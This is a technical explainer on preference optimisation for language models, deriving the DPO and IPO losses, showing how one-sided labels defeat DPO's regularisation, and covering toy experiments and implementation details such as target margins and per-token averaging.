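# Squared-loss preference optimisation and reference policies in language model training

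## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards responses like the preferred ones. Developers apply it after the model has learned from a large body of text and then from demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies a logistic loss to each pair. Squared-loss methods, chiefly identity preference optimisation (IPO), were developed in response to a fault in DPO. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the term that should keep the model near its starting point stops doing so. The fault is easiest to see in DPO's derivation.

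### Pairs, labels and log-probabilities

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to produce a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and could also call a pair equal or refuse to compare it. For language models, the outputs compared are texts. Labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A classifier can also choose between outputs. In one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a sentiment classifier to pick the winners among continuations of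 film reviews.

Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one. The label recording which response is preferred is noisy, so it is better treated as one toss of a biased coin than as a fact about the pair. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that the question of which output is better has no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two are similar. Rafailov and colleagues found that people comparing pairs of summaries agreed with each other 65% of the time when the two sources were close in quality and 87% of the time when one was clearly worse.

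A language model enters the mathematics as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, all tokens before t)

These sums can be large in magnitude. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. Computing this number takes one pass of the model over existing text, with no generation, so a policy can learn from responses that another model wrote.

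### Rewards and the pull of the reference policy

What biases the coin? The usual answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

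The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, and 4.6 gives 0.99. No finite difference gives exactly 1, and this leads to the problem with DPO. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. The scheme is an assumption, and real judges violate it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

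In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a separate network, the reward model, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs. They then train the policy to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting:

maximise over π: E_π[r(x, y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses that π produces. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The KL divergence is E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength τ sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues, like many papers and libraries, write it as β. They include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without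 the penalty tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add to one. The proof is short. Fold the reward into the logarithm, then multiply and divide by Z(x):

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −τ·E_π[log(π / (π_ref·exp(r/τ)))] = −τ·KL(π ‖ π*) + τ·log Z(x)

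The last term does not involve π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, exactly when π = π*.

So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward, and τ sets how strong the reweighting is. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one unit, the better response gets probability 0.73 at τ = 1. At τ = 10 it gets 0.52, barely above its original 0.5, and at τ = 0.1 the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1.

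### Turning the formula round

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can evaluate π* directly. RLHF gets round this with reinforcement learning, which means sampling from the policy throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ·log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, and that reward is readable from the policy's own probabilities, apart from the Z(x) term. Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is τ times a quantity that the rest of the subject turns on, the log-ratio gap:

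h = log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

At the start of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference, h is zero. If h reaches 3, the policy's odds of writing y_w rather than y_l are about 20 times the reference policy's odds. Computing h takes four log-probabilities, two from each model. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert implements the whole loss in four lines of code, most of them subtractions.

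Under Bradley-Terry the probability of the observed label is now σ(τh), and maximising the likelihood of the data means minimising

L_DPO = −log σ(τh)

averaged over pairs. There is no reward model and no sampling during training. In the original recipe the reference policy itself generates both responses, but Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets, and the loss accepts pairs from any sampling policy μ. If the model behind the dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference. The method spread quickly once people had found workable data and settings, which by Lambert's account took until the autumn of 2023. Lambert now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within many rounds of post-training.

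Rewards can be exchanged for policies exactly if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, as a table with a separately adjustable entry for every response could. A network with a fixed number of weights can express only some reward functions this way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that DPO can then learn the wrong reward even with unlimited data. The squared loss was a response to a different problem, which occurs even with the ideal table.

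### When the label always points one way

Suppose every judge prefers y_w, so that the true preference is exactly 1. Bradley-Terry can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. In the closed form, the loser's probability relative to the winner's is

π*(y_l|x)/π*(y_w|x) = (π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))·exp(−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/τ)

and infinity divided by τ is still infinity. The right-hand side is zero for every finite τ, and the optimal policy never produces y_l, however probable the reference policy made it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out this argument. They add that the regularisation fades gradually as preferences approach certainty. The table works the formula through for two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, and gives the probability of the winner under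 the optimal policy.

| True preference for the winner | Reward difference | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At τ = 100, the policy barely moves from the reference as the preference probability rises from 0.8 to 0.999, but when the preference probability reaches 1, the policy puts all its probability on the preferred response.

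Even if judges are rarely unanimous, most datasets hold only one label per pair, so the observed preference for each pair is either 0 or 1. If the true preference for the better response is 0.8, the label favours that response 80% of the time, which makes the observed preference 1 and the fitted reward difference infinite, when it should be 1.39. The other 20% of the time, the label favours the worse response, and the optimal policy gives the better one zero probability. A few more labels only partly help, since five judges would still all favour the better response about a third of the time.

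In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for a whole dataset. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for each response, every minimiser of the DPO loss sends h to infinity on every pair, for any τ above zero. They also show that the minimisers need not give the winners much probability. Sending the losers' probabilities to zero is enough if the winners keep some probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can end up on text that appears nowhere in the data.

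The problem also occurs when pairs overlap. Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy over three actions on three comparisons, in which a was preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every τ they tried, whereas the IPO policy stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

How much of this reaches a real training run is less clear, because the argument concerns where the loss is lowest and a run stops well before that. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

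−τ·σ(−τh)·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

so each pair pushes the winner up and the loser down with a weight of σ(−τh). At τ = 0.1 the weight is 0.5 when h is 0, 0.27 when h is 10, and 0.01 when h is 46. It never reaches zero, and nothing in the loss ever pushes h back down. But a larger τ makes the weight fade at a smaller gap, so in a short run τ still has a say in how far the policy drifts. Fisch and colleagues put it that τ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution without changing the destination. The practical safeguard is then the length of the run, and τ no longer means what the objective said it meant.

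A second doubt concerns the assumption that each response has its own free parameter. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, so fitting one label should limit how closely it can fit a contradictory label on a similar pair. Fisch and colleagues answer that policies have billions of parameters, far more than the number of preference pairs. This makes it plausible that a network could fit every label, but does not establish that one does so in an ordinary training run.

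### Why a separate reward model hides the problem

In theory, RLHF fails in the same way as DPO because it uses the same Bradley-Terry model and the same penalty. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, and with one-sided labels neither has a finite reward to converge to. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the reward model's failure with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first option is compared with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The first should beat the third 73% of the time, but a reward model fitted to completion puts the two infinitely far apart, and with probability 0.27 it ranks the third higher.

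RLHF is protected because nobody fits the reward model to completion. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, tuning the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also averaged several reward models and assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random. The InstructGPT researchers found that their reward model tended to overfit after a single pass over the data, which is a reason to stop after one pass. A reward model stopped early might score y_w above y_l by 2, say, whereas fitting the labels exactly would require an infinite gap. The second stage of training then uses a finite gap, so τ works as intended. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, y_w gets probability 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.55 at τ = 10.

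Azar and colleagues conclude that the underfitting is crucial to RLHF's regularisation, and that DPO lost it by removing the reward model. This explanation fits the mathematics well, but their experiments test it only on toy problems with a handful of actions, not on a language model. It also suggests two fixes. Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model and train the policy to match its finite score differences. Azar and colleagues keep DPO's single stage and replace the logistic loss with a squared one, which gives h a finite optimum however one-sided the labels are.

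## Deriving the IPO loss and its target margin

IPO's squared loss follows from a change to the training objective. Azar and colleagues start from an objective general enough to include RLHF and DPO. They pick a case in which no response can receive an infinite reward, then look for a loss that reaches the same policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### An objective in terms of preference probabilities

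RLHF maximises a reward that engineers have to infer from comparisons. The general objective uses the comparison probabilities directly. Let p(y ≻ y') be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y' (the prompt x is the same throughout, so it drops out of the notation), and let μ be the sampling policy that wrote the responses. Let Ψ be any function that turns a probability into a number and never decreases as the probability rises. The objective, which Azar and colleagues call ΨPO, is

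maximise over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from μ

The policy gains by producing responses that beat those of μ, and it pays the same KL penalty as in RLHF.

When Ψ is the logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), it inverts the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), leaving r(y) − r(y'). Averaging this over y' gives r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective is therefore equivalent to the RLHF objective, and because DPO has the same solution, this choice of Ψ covers both methods.

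The logit has no upper limit, which is why one-sided labels make the KL penalty ineffective. It also gives too much weight to small gains near certainty. Raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more to the logit than raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, although it changes the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

The identity, Ψ(q) = q, never exceeds 1. Suppose the reference policy and μ both give two responses a probability of one half each, and every judge prefers the first. Moving all the probability onto the first response produces a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69τ. The same move raises the policy's average chance of beating a response from μ from 0.5 to 0.75. At τ = 1 that gain of 0.25 is smaller than the penalty of 0.69, and the best policy gives the first response a probability well below 1.

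Any bounded Ψ would have this effect. Azar and colleagues pick the identity as a particularly natural one, and identity preference optimisation takes its name from it. The objective is now

maximise over π: p(π ≻ μ) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where p(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a response from π beats a response from μ. Nothing in it assumes Bradley-Terry, since each response has an average win rate even when preferences run in a cycle.

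Choosing the identity gives up any measure of how strongly judges feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies the quantity that IPO maximises as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a third of readers strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, although the other two have higher average rewards. But the rewards imply win rates of about 0.502 for the medium summary and 0.499 for each of the others, so at τ = 0.1 IPO would raise the odds of the medium one by only about 3%.

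### From the closed form to a squared loss

Write w(y) for p(y ≻ μ), the average win rate of y against responses from μ. The identity objective has the same form as the RLHF objective with w(y) in the place of the reward, so the closed form carries over:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

Dividing this expression for y by the one for y' removes Z, and taking logarithms gives the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy for any two responses:

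h*(y, y') = [w(y) − w(y')]/τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h* cannot exceed 1/τ. Whatever the labels, the optimal policy changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), though this bound is loose when τ is small.

Engineers could in principle train on this objective with reinforcement learning, using an estimate of w(y) as the reward. That would bring back both of the costs that DPO removed. DPO's route through the Bradley-Terry likelihood is not available either, because the objective no longer assumes Bradley-Terry. Azar and colleagues treat the formula for h* as a set of equations instead, one for each pair of responses, and penalise the squared error in each:

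L(π) = E[(h(y, y') − [w(y) − w(y')]/τ)²], with y and y' both drawn from μ

This is zero at π*, and a squared error can go no lower.

### One label in place of two win rates

The loss is unusable as it stands, because nobody knows the win rates. Estimating w(y) for a single response would mean comparing it with many others, and a typical dataset compares it with one. Azar and colleagues replace the whole difference in win rates with the one label that the dataset holds. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y'. The new loss is

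E[(h(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)²]

The replacement is valid only over all pairs together, and it looks wrong for any particular pair. If y and y' are equally good, they have the same win rate and the correct target is 0, but the label averages one half, which makes the average target 1/(2τ). The proof that the replacement is valid depends on how the pairs arose.

Expand both squares. Each contains the same h² term and a last term that does not involve π. Only the cross-terms can differ, so the two losses have the same minimum if

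E[h·I] = E[h·(w(y) − w(y'))]

Let a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y') = a(y) − a(y'). The right-hand side multiplies out to

E[a(y)w(y)] + E[a(y')w(y')] − E[a(y)w(y')] − E[a(y')w(y)]

The first two terms are equal because y and y' come from the same distribution. In each of the last two, the factors belong to different responses, so if the responses are independent draws, the average equals E[a]·E[w]. E[w] is one half because two draws from the same policy are equally likely to win. The total is therefore 2E[a·w] − E[a].

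The left-hand side is

E[a(y)·I(y, y')] − E[a(y')·I(y, y')]

In the first term, we hold y fixed and average over its opponents. These are drawn from μ independently of y, so the label's average is w(y) and the term becomes E[a·w]. In the second term, we hold y' fixed. The probability that y beats it is 1 − w(y'), so the term becomes E[a] − E[a·w]. Subtracting the second term from the first gives 2E[a·w] − E[a] again, so the cross-terms match.

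Using the identity for Ψ also makes it possible to train on one label per pair. A label is 0 or 1, so the average of any function of it is a linear function of the preference probability. A bounded but nonlinear Ψ would also have kept the KL penalty effective, but it would have required more than one label per pair.

### Where the factor of one half comes from

Datasets store the winner first. Read in that order, every label is 1 and every target is 1/τ, which does not match the derivation, where the two responses come in random order and the label is 0 half the time. Azar and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Swapping the responses changes the sign of h. With h now standing for the gap of the winner over the loser, the average of the two entries is

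½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The target margin 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between the targets for the two orders of a pair, 1/τ and 0. Using both orders also makes the loss less noisy than picking one at random for each pair. If a programmer mistakenly writes 1/τ instead of 1/(2τ), the run shows no visible fault, but the policy trains with a regularisation strength of τ/2.

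The derivative of the loss with respect to h is 2h − 1/τ. It is negative below the margin, zero at the margin and positive above it, so a gradient step on a pair that has overshot the margin lowers h, which never happens under DPO. At the start of training, when h is 0, the derivative is −1/τ, or −10 at τ = 0.1. Azar and colleagues' preprint, last revised in November 2023, uses this form of the loss, whereas their 2024 conference version multiplies it by τ. The extra factor doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the initial derivative −1 for every τ, so the two versions need different learning rates.

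### Why there is only one minimum

A loss that is zero at π* could also be zero, or have a dip, somewhere else. Azar and colleagues prove that it does not, provided μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the search is over policies that do likewise. Give each response y its own adjustable score s(y), and let the policy's probabilities be proportional to exp(s(y)). Then h depends on the scores only through s(y) − s(y'), and the loss is a quadratic whose curved part is

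Σ μ(y)·μ(y')·(s(y) − s(y'))², summed over all pairs

This sum is positive unless all the scores are equal. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction except adding the same number to every score, which leaves the policy unchanged. Apart from that shift, the loss has a single lowest point. This argument applies to a table of scores. A network's scores depend on its weights in a more complicated way, so its loss as a function of those weights need not have this shape.

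Without the condition on μ, the loss may not have a unique minimiser. Suppose π_ref spreads its probability evenly over three responses, but μ produces only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the third, so infinitely many policies minimise it. An ordinary dataset has this problem for every prompt, since it covers only a few of the possible responses.

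Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, come at the result from the other side, starting with the squared loss and solving for the policy. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives a condition that holds for any collection of pairs, however they arose:

a(y) − (average of a over the opponents of y) = (share of comparisons y won − share it lost)/(2τ)

If both members of every pair are drawn independently from μ, every response is compared with the same distribution of responses, so the average on the left is constant for a given prompt. The right-hand side is (2w(y) − 1)/(2τ), so a(y) equals w(y)/τ plus a constant, which recovers the closed form.

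### Pairs that are not independent draws

If different responses are compared with different opponents, the average on the left no longer cancels. Suppose engineers draw four responses to each prompt, rank them, and keep the best and the worst as a pair. Assuming a consistent judge, a response that is better than 75% of what μ produces wins 75% of its comparisons in random pairs. In the selected pairs, it is the best of four 27 times as often as the worst, so it wins 96% of its comparisons, mostly against unusually bad opponents.

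The loss still has a finite target, and h still stops growing. But the optimal policy is no longer the reference policy reweighted by win rate against μ, and τ is no longer the weight on the KL penalty in the objective the derivation started from. A value of τ that worked on random pairs may not be right for selected ones.

One remedy is to reinterpret the margin. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) applies the IPO loss to best-and-worst pairs, with the best-of-n policy, which draws n responses and returns the best, as the target. For each n, only one setting is then correct, the one that matches the gap between best and worst under that policy. If no two responses tie, this gap averages (n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. In IPO's terms, τ would have to fall from 0.5 to about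 0.03 as n rises from 2 to 8.

The other remedy is to collect more labels. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) covers the case where a sampler other than μ chooses y and y'. Its method draws a third response y'' from μ, compares y and y' with it, and uses [I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')]/τ as the target. This target is correct on average for each individual pair, so the method needs no assumption about where y and y' came from. However, it requires two comparisons per pair instead of one, and continued access to μ.

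### Two responses

Let the reference policy and μ both be uniform over two responses, and let p be the probability that a judge prefers the first. A fraction p of the labels set a target of 1/(2τ) for its gap over the second, and the rest set a target of −1/(2τ). The value with the least squared error is the average target:

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ)

The winner's probability is σ(h). DPO on the same data gives a gap of log(p/(1 − p))/τ.

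| True preference for the winner | τ | Gap under IPO | Winner's probability under IPO | Gap under DPO | Winner's probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.953 | 13.9 | 0.999999 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 1.39 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.14 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | infinite | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | infinite | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.512 | infinite | 1 |

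Under IPO, going from a preference of 0.8 to unanimity multiplies the gap by 1.67 at every τ. The table also shows that the same τ produces different gaps under the two losses. When judges are close to indifferent, DPO's gap in this example is about four times IPO's, and the ratio grows as their preference strengthens. Carrying a τ over from one loss to the other therefore changes the strength of the regularisation.

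The rows for p = 0.8 assume many labels on the same pair. With only one label, a policy with a free parameter for each response reaches the full margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred. At τ = 1, the better response gets a probability of 0.622 if the label is right and 0.378 if it is wrong. So IPO fits a wrong label as closely as DPO does, but its target margin limits the damage.

### Three responses

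When pairs share responses, the policy may be unable to meet the target margin on all of them. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over a, b and c, and the dataset has one comparison of each pair, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. At τ = 0.5 the target margin is 1. The three log-probability gaps cannot all equal 1, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two.

Response a won both its comparisons, b won one and lost one, and c lost both. Applying the condition on wins and losses to each response gives log-ratios of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, up to a shared constant. The gaps are therefore 2/3 for a over b, 2/3 for b over c, and 4/3 for a over c. After normalising, the probabilities are about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. Two gaps are below the margin and one is above it, so the average loss at the minimum is 1/9 rather than zero.

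The average gap here is 8/9, slightly below the target, and in general the average gap for a table of scores cannot exceed the target. At the minimum, rescaling all the log-ratios by a common factor cannot lower the loss, so the average of h² equals the margin times the average of h. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the average gap over the training pairs is at most 1/(2τ). It equals 1/(2τ) only if every pair has a gap equal to the margin, as happens when no response appears in more than one pair.

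### Experiments on toy policies

Azar and colleagues trained a policy consisting of three adjustable scores on the ordered three-response dataset. They used Adam, a standard optimiser, for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement from the dataset's three. Results barely varied across the 10 random seeds they ran for each setting. As noted earlier, τ had no effect under DPO here. Under IPO, the exact solution puts the probability of a at 0.96 for τ = 0.1 and 0.45 for τ = 1. The only other kind of dataset with one comparison per pair is the cycle in which c beats a. Each response then wins once and loses once, and both DPO and IPO return the reference policy.

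A larger experiment used 1,000 possible responses and a judge with no preferences, so that p(y ≻ y') was one half for every pair. The correct policy is then the uniform reference policy. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 comparisons at random, an average of two per response. By chance, some responses only won and many only lost. At low τ, both methods fitted this noise. As τ rose, IPO returned to a nearly uniform policy but DPO did not. In DPO's low-τ runs, the probability of some unlucky responses fell to around exp(−57). With 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as data accumulated, and IPO did so with a fraction of the comparisons DPO needed.

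These results show that τ still regularises the policy under IPO when the labels are pure noise. They are less informative about which method learns more from real preferences, because the reference policy was already the right answer, so any method that stayed near it would have scored well.

The last experiment used four responses whose preferences contain a cycle. Each entry is the probability that the response in the row beats the one in the column. The final column, calculated from the others, is each response's average win rate if μ is uniform.

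| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |

Here y1 usually beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, while y4 beats all three. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured y4 and DPO favoured y1. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99, which is large on the logit scale. They also report that a larger τ kept IPO, but not DPO, near the uniform reference policy.

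The closed form predicts IPO's choice, giving y4 a probability of about 0.78. DPO's choice is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues prove that at DPO's exact minimum, the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities reproduce every response's average win rate against μ. A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher fitted reward, so with a uniform reference policy, DPO and IPO rank the responses identically, whatever μ is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reaches the same conclusion about DPO's ranking in the limit of unlimited data. For this matrix, DPO's exact solution at τ = 0.1 gives y4 a probability above 0.999. Even on the logit scale, y4's average is higher than y1's, at 0.82 against 0.60.

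The report about τ has a similar problem. No preference between two different responses in the matrix is 0 or 1, so the fitted rewards are finite and a large enough τ must bring DPO back to the reference policy. A small or uneven sample of comparisons could explain both results. If y1 never lost in the sample, its fitted reward would be infinite. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) also notes that a Bradley-Terry fit is certain to rank options by average win rate only when every pair has the same number of comparisons. So the experiment may well show DPO overfitting a sample, but it is not evidence that the two losses favour different responses when the preferences are known exactly.

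## Computing the loss and setting the margin

IPO and DPO both compute the log-ratio gap h, and their training code differs almost entirely in the line that turns h into a loss. In IPO, that line contains the target margin, 1/(2τ). The same parameter value can produce very different margins, because papers and libraries define the parameter differently and some code divides log-probabilities by the number of tokens.

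### One batch

Each response passes through two models, the policy and the reference policy. At every position, each model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The code converts these scores to log-probabilities and selects the one for the token that comes next in the response. It then adds up the selected log-probabilities, excluding those for the prompt and any padding.

Only the policy's pass needs gradients. A fixed reference policy always gives the same log-probabilities, so engineers can compute them once for the whole dataset and keep the reference model out of memory during training. TRL, the open-source library documented in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, has a setting for this. TRL also turns off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, by default. With dropout on, h would not be exactly zero at the start, even though the policy and reference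 are identical at that point.

Take one pair with these invented totals:

| | Policy | Reference policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_w | −120 | −123 | 3 |
| y_l | −95 | −94 | −1 |

The gap h is 3 − (−1) = 4. At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5, so the loss is (4 − 5)² = 1. The loss for the batch is the average over its pairs.

The policy in this example is still far more likely to write y_l than y_w, by 25 on the log scale. The difference was 29 under the reference policy, and a gap of exactly 5 would reduce it to 24. Reaching the target means that the better response has become more likely relative to the worse one by the set amount, but the worse one can still be more likely overall.

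### Pairs past the target

The gradient for one pair is

2(h − 1/(2τ))·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

The reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the first factor but contribute no gradient. In the example the first factor is −2, and a step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. If updates on other pairs then bring h to 7.5, the factor becomes +5, and the next step on this pair lowers the log-probability of y_w and raises that of y_l. DPO's factor at the same point is −0.03, so a DPO step would still raise y_w's log-probability and lower y_l's.

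The squared loss pushes a pair back when h exceeds the target, which can seem unnecessary because the policy already gets that pair right. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and IPO as members of a family of losses, each applying a different convex function to h. The family also includes the truncated square, which matches the squared loss below the target and is zero above it, so it never pushes a pair back.

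The drawback is that the minimum is no longer unique. In the earlier example with three ordered responses and a margin of 1, the IPO loss is lowest at gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The truncated square is zero at gaps of 1, 1 and 2, but also at 10, 10 and 20. A run that starts from the reference policy will probably stop near the smaller gaps, but then the optimiser is limiting the drift, rather than the loss.

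A weakness of the squared loss is that its gradient has no upper limit, whereas the factor in DPO's gradient never exceeds τ in size. At τ = 0.1, an IPO pair with h = −45 has a factor of −100, ten times the value at the start of training, and a few such pairs can dominate a batch's gradient.

### The same loss in other notation

Multiplying the loss by τ and expanding the square gives

τ(h − 1/(2τ))² = −h + τh² + 1/(4τ)

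The last term is constant, and so is the reference policy's share of −h. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, therefore minimise

−log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] + τh²

In this form, the first term pulls the two responses apart with a constant force, and the second, weighted by τ, penalises the squared departure from the reference policy. Their gradients cancel at h = 1/(2τ).

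Other sources write the loss with different letters and factors. Tang and colleagues use (βh − 1)², and a PyTorch guide by walkinglabs uses (βh − 1/2)². Chen and colleagues set the target at β/2, so in their version a larger β means weaker regularisation. For each version, the table gives the setting that produces a margin of 5 and the slope of the loss with respect to h at the start of training.

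| Loss as written | Relation to τ | Setting for a margin of 5 | Slope at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2β))² | β = τ | 0.1 | −10 |
| (βh − 1/2)² | β = τ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (βh − 1)² | β = 2τ | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| (h − β/2)² | β = 1/τ | 10 | −10 |
| −h + βh² | β = τ | 0.1 | −1 |

Copying β = 0.1 from a paper that uses (βh − 1)² into code that uses (h − 1/(2β))² halves the margin from 10 to 5.

The differences in slope matter less under Adam, the usual optimiser, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The factor can still matter when gradients are clipped. By default, Hugging Face's trainer scales down any batch gradient whose norm is above 1. If the loss is steep enough for most batches to exceed that limit, a batch close to its target moves the weights as much as one far from it. The factor also matters when engineers add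 a second loss, such as a supervised loss on the preferred responses, because it changes the relative weight of the two losses.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The derivation of IPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response. Some code divides each response's log-ratio by its length before taking the difference:

(1/|y_w|)·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (1/|y_l|)·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

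Here |y| is the number of tokens in y. If both responses have 200 tokens, a total gap of 5 is an average gap of 0.025. The same value of τ therefore sets margins that differ by a factor of 200 under the two rules.

| τ | Target margin | Gap per token if the code sums | Total gap if the code averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.025 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 10 |
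| 20 | 0.025 | 0.000125 | 5 |

An average gap of 5 is out of reach in practice. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner's tokens an average log-probability of −1. No probability can exceed one, so the winner can contribute at most 1 to the gap. The loser would have to contribute the other 4, which requires making its tokens about 55 times less likely on average. At gaps far below 5, the slope of the loss is still close to its initial −10, and τ does not limit how far the policy moves.

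When the responses differ in length, summing and averaging the per-token log-ratios can give gaps with opposite signs. For example, if the winner's log-ratio totals 3 over 300 tokens and the loser's totals 2 over 100, the summed gap is 1 and the averaged gap is −0.01.

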